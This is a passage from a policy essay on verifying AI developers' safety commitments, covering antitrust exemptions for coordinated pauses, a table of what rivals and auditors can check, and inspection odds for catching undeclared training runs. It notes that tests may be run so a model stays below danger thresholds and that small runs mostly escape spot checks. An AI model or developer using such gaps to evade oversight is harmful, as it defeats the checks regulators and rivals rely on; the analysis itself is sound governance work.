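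However, a pause that only the leading developers keep would let smaller rivals catch up. The worry about sheltering incumbents is stronger for a standard that every company must meet, or for a pause that the leaders ask the government to extend to everyone else. An antitrust exemption would be easier to defend if it expired automatically, excluded discussion of prices, and let smaller developers challenge the tests.

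### What can anyone check today?

Legal permission would be of little use for a norm that nobody could verify.

| Subject | What rivals can check | What a third party with access can check | What nobody can yet confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | The date, the terms and how well safeguards resist attacks | Whether the company released the same version it tested | Everything that users will manage to do with the model |
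| Test results | Whether a report exists, and some results, by testing the public model | Unpublished results and how staff ran the tests | Whether the tests revealed all of a model's dangerous abilities |
| Training runs | Very little beyond leaks and the size of data centres | Schedules, logs and the use of computing power | That a company has no run on computers it did not declare |
| Internal models | Only what the company discloses or employees reveal | The models and records that the company provides | A complete list of every developer's models |

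Developers can check from the outside whether rivals follow norms about publishing safety reports, restricting access and putting safeguards on public models, and they can respond to what they see without anyone's permission. But they can't tell whether a report is complete. Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer may, even unintentionally, run its tests in a way that keeps a model below the danger threshold.

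Norms about unpublished test results, internal security and large training runs need a third party to check compliance. Embedded evaluators and the auditors planned under the White House accord could do some of this checking, but neither arrangement guarantees that rivals will learn about a breach. They need to know if their own restraint depends on others' compliance. An evaluator that told rivals only whether a company had kept its promise would create less antitrust risk than one that passed on release dates or technical secrets.

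Large runs should be easier to verify than small experiments. Suppose an evaluator has a 10% chance of visiting each of a company's computing clusters each month, and always recognises a forbidden run. A run that occupies ten clusters for six months has a 99.8% chance of being discovered, because the evaluator has 60 opportunities to find it. An experiment on one cluster for two months has only a 19% chance. Both figures assume the company has declared all its clusters, including any it rents.

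Nobody can yet verify a general promise to slow down. An evaluator might confirm that Anthropic delayed pretraining until January, but not how much of the lost time the company made up through other research. An international pause like the one Anthropic proposed in June would be even harder to check, because no inspector appears to have the necessary access to the leading developers in both the United States and China.
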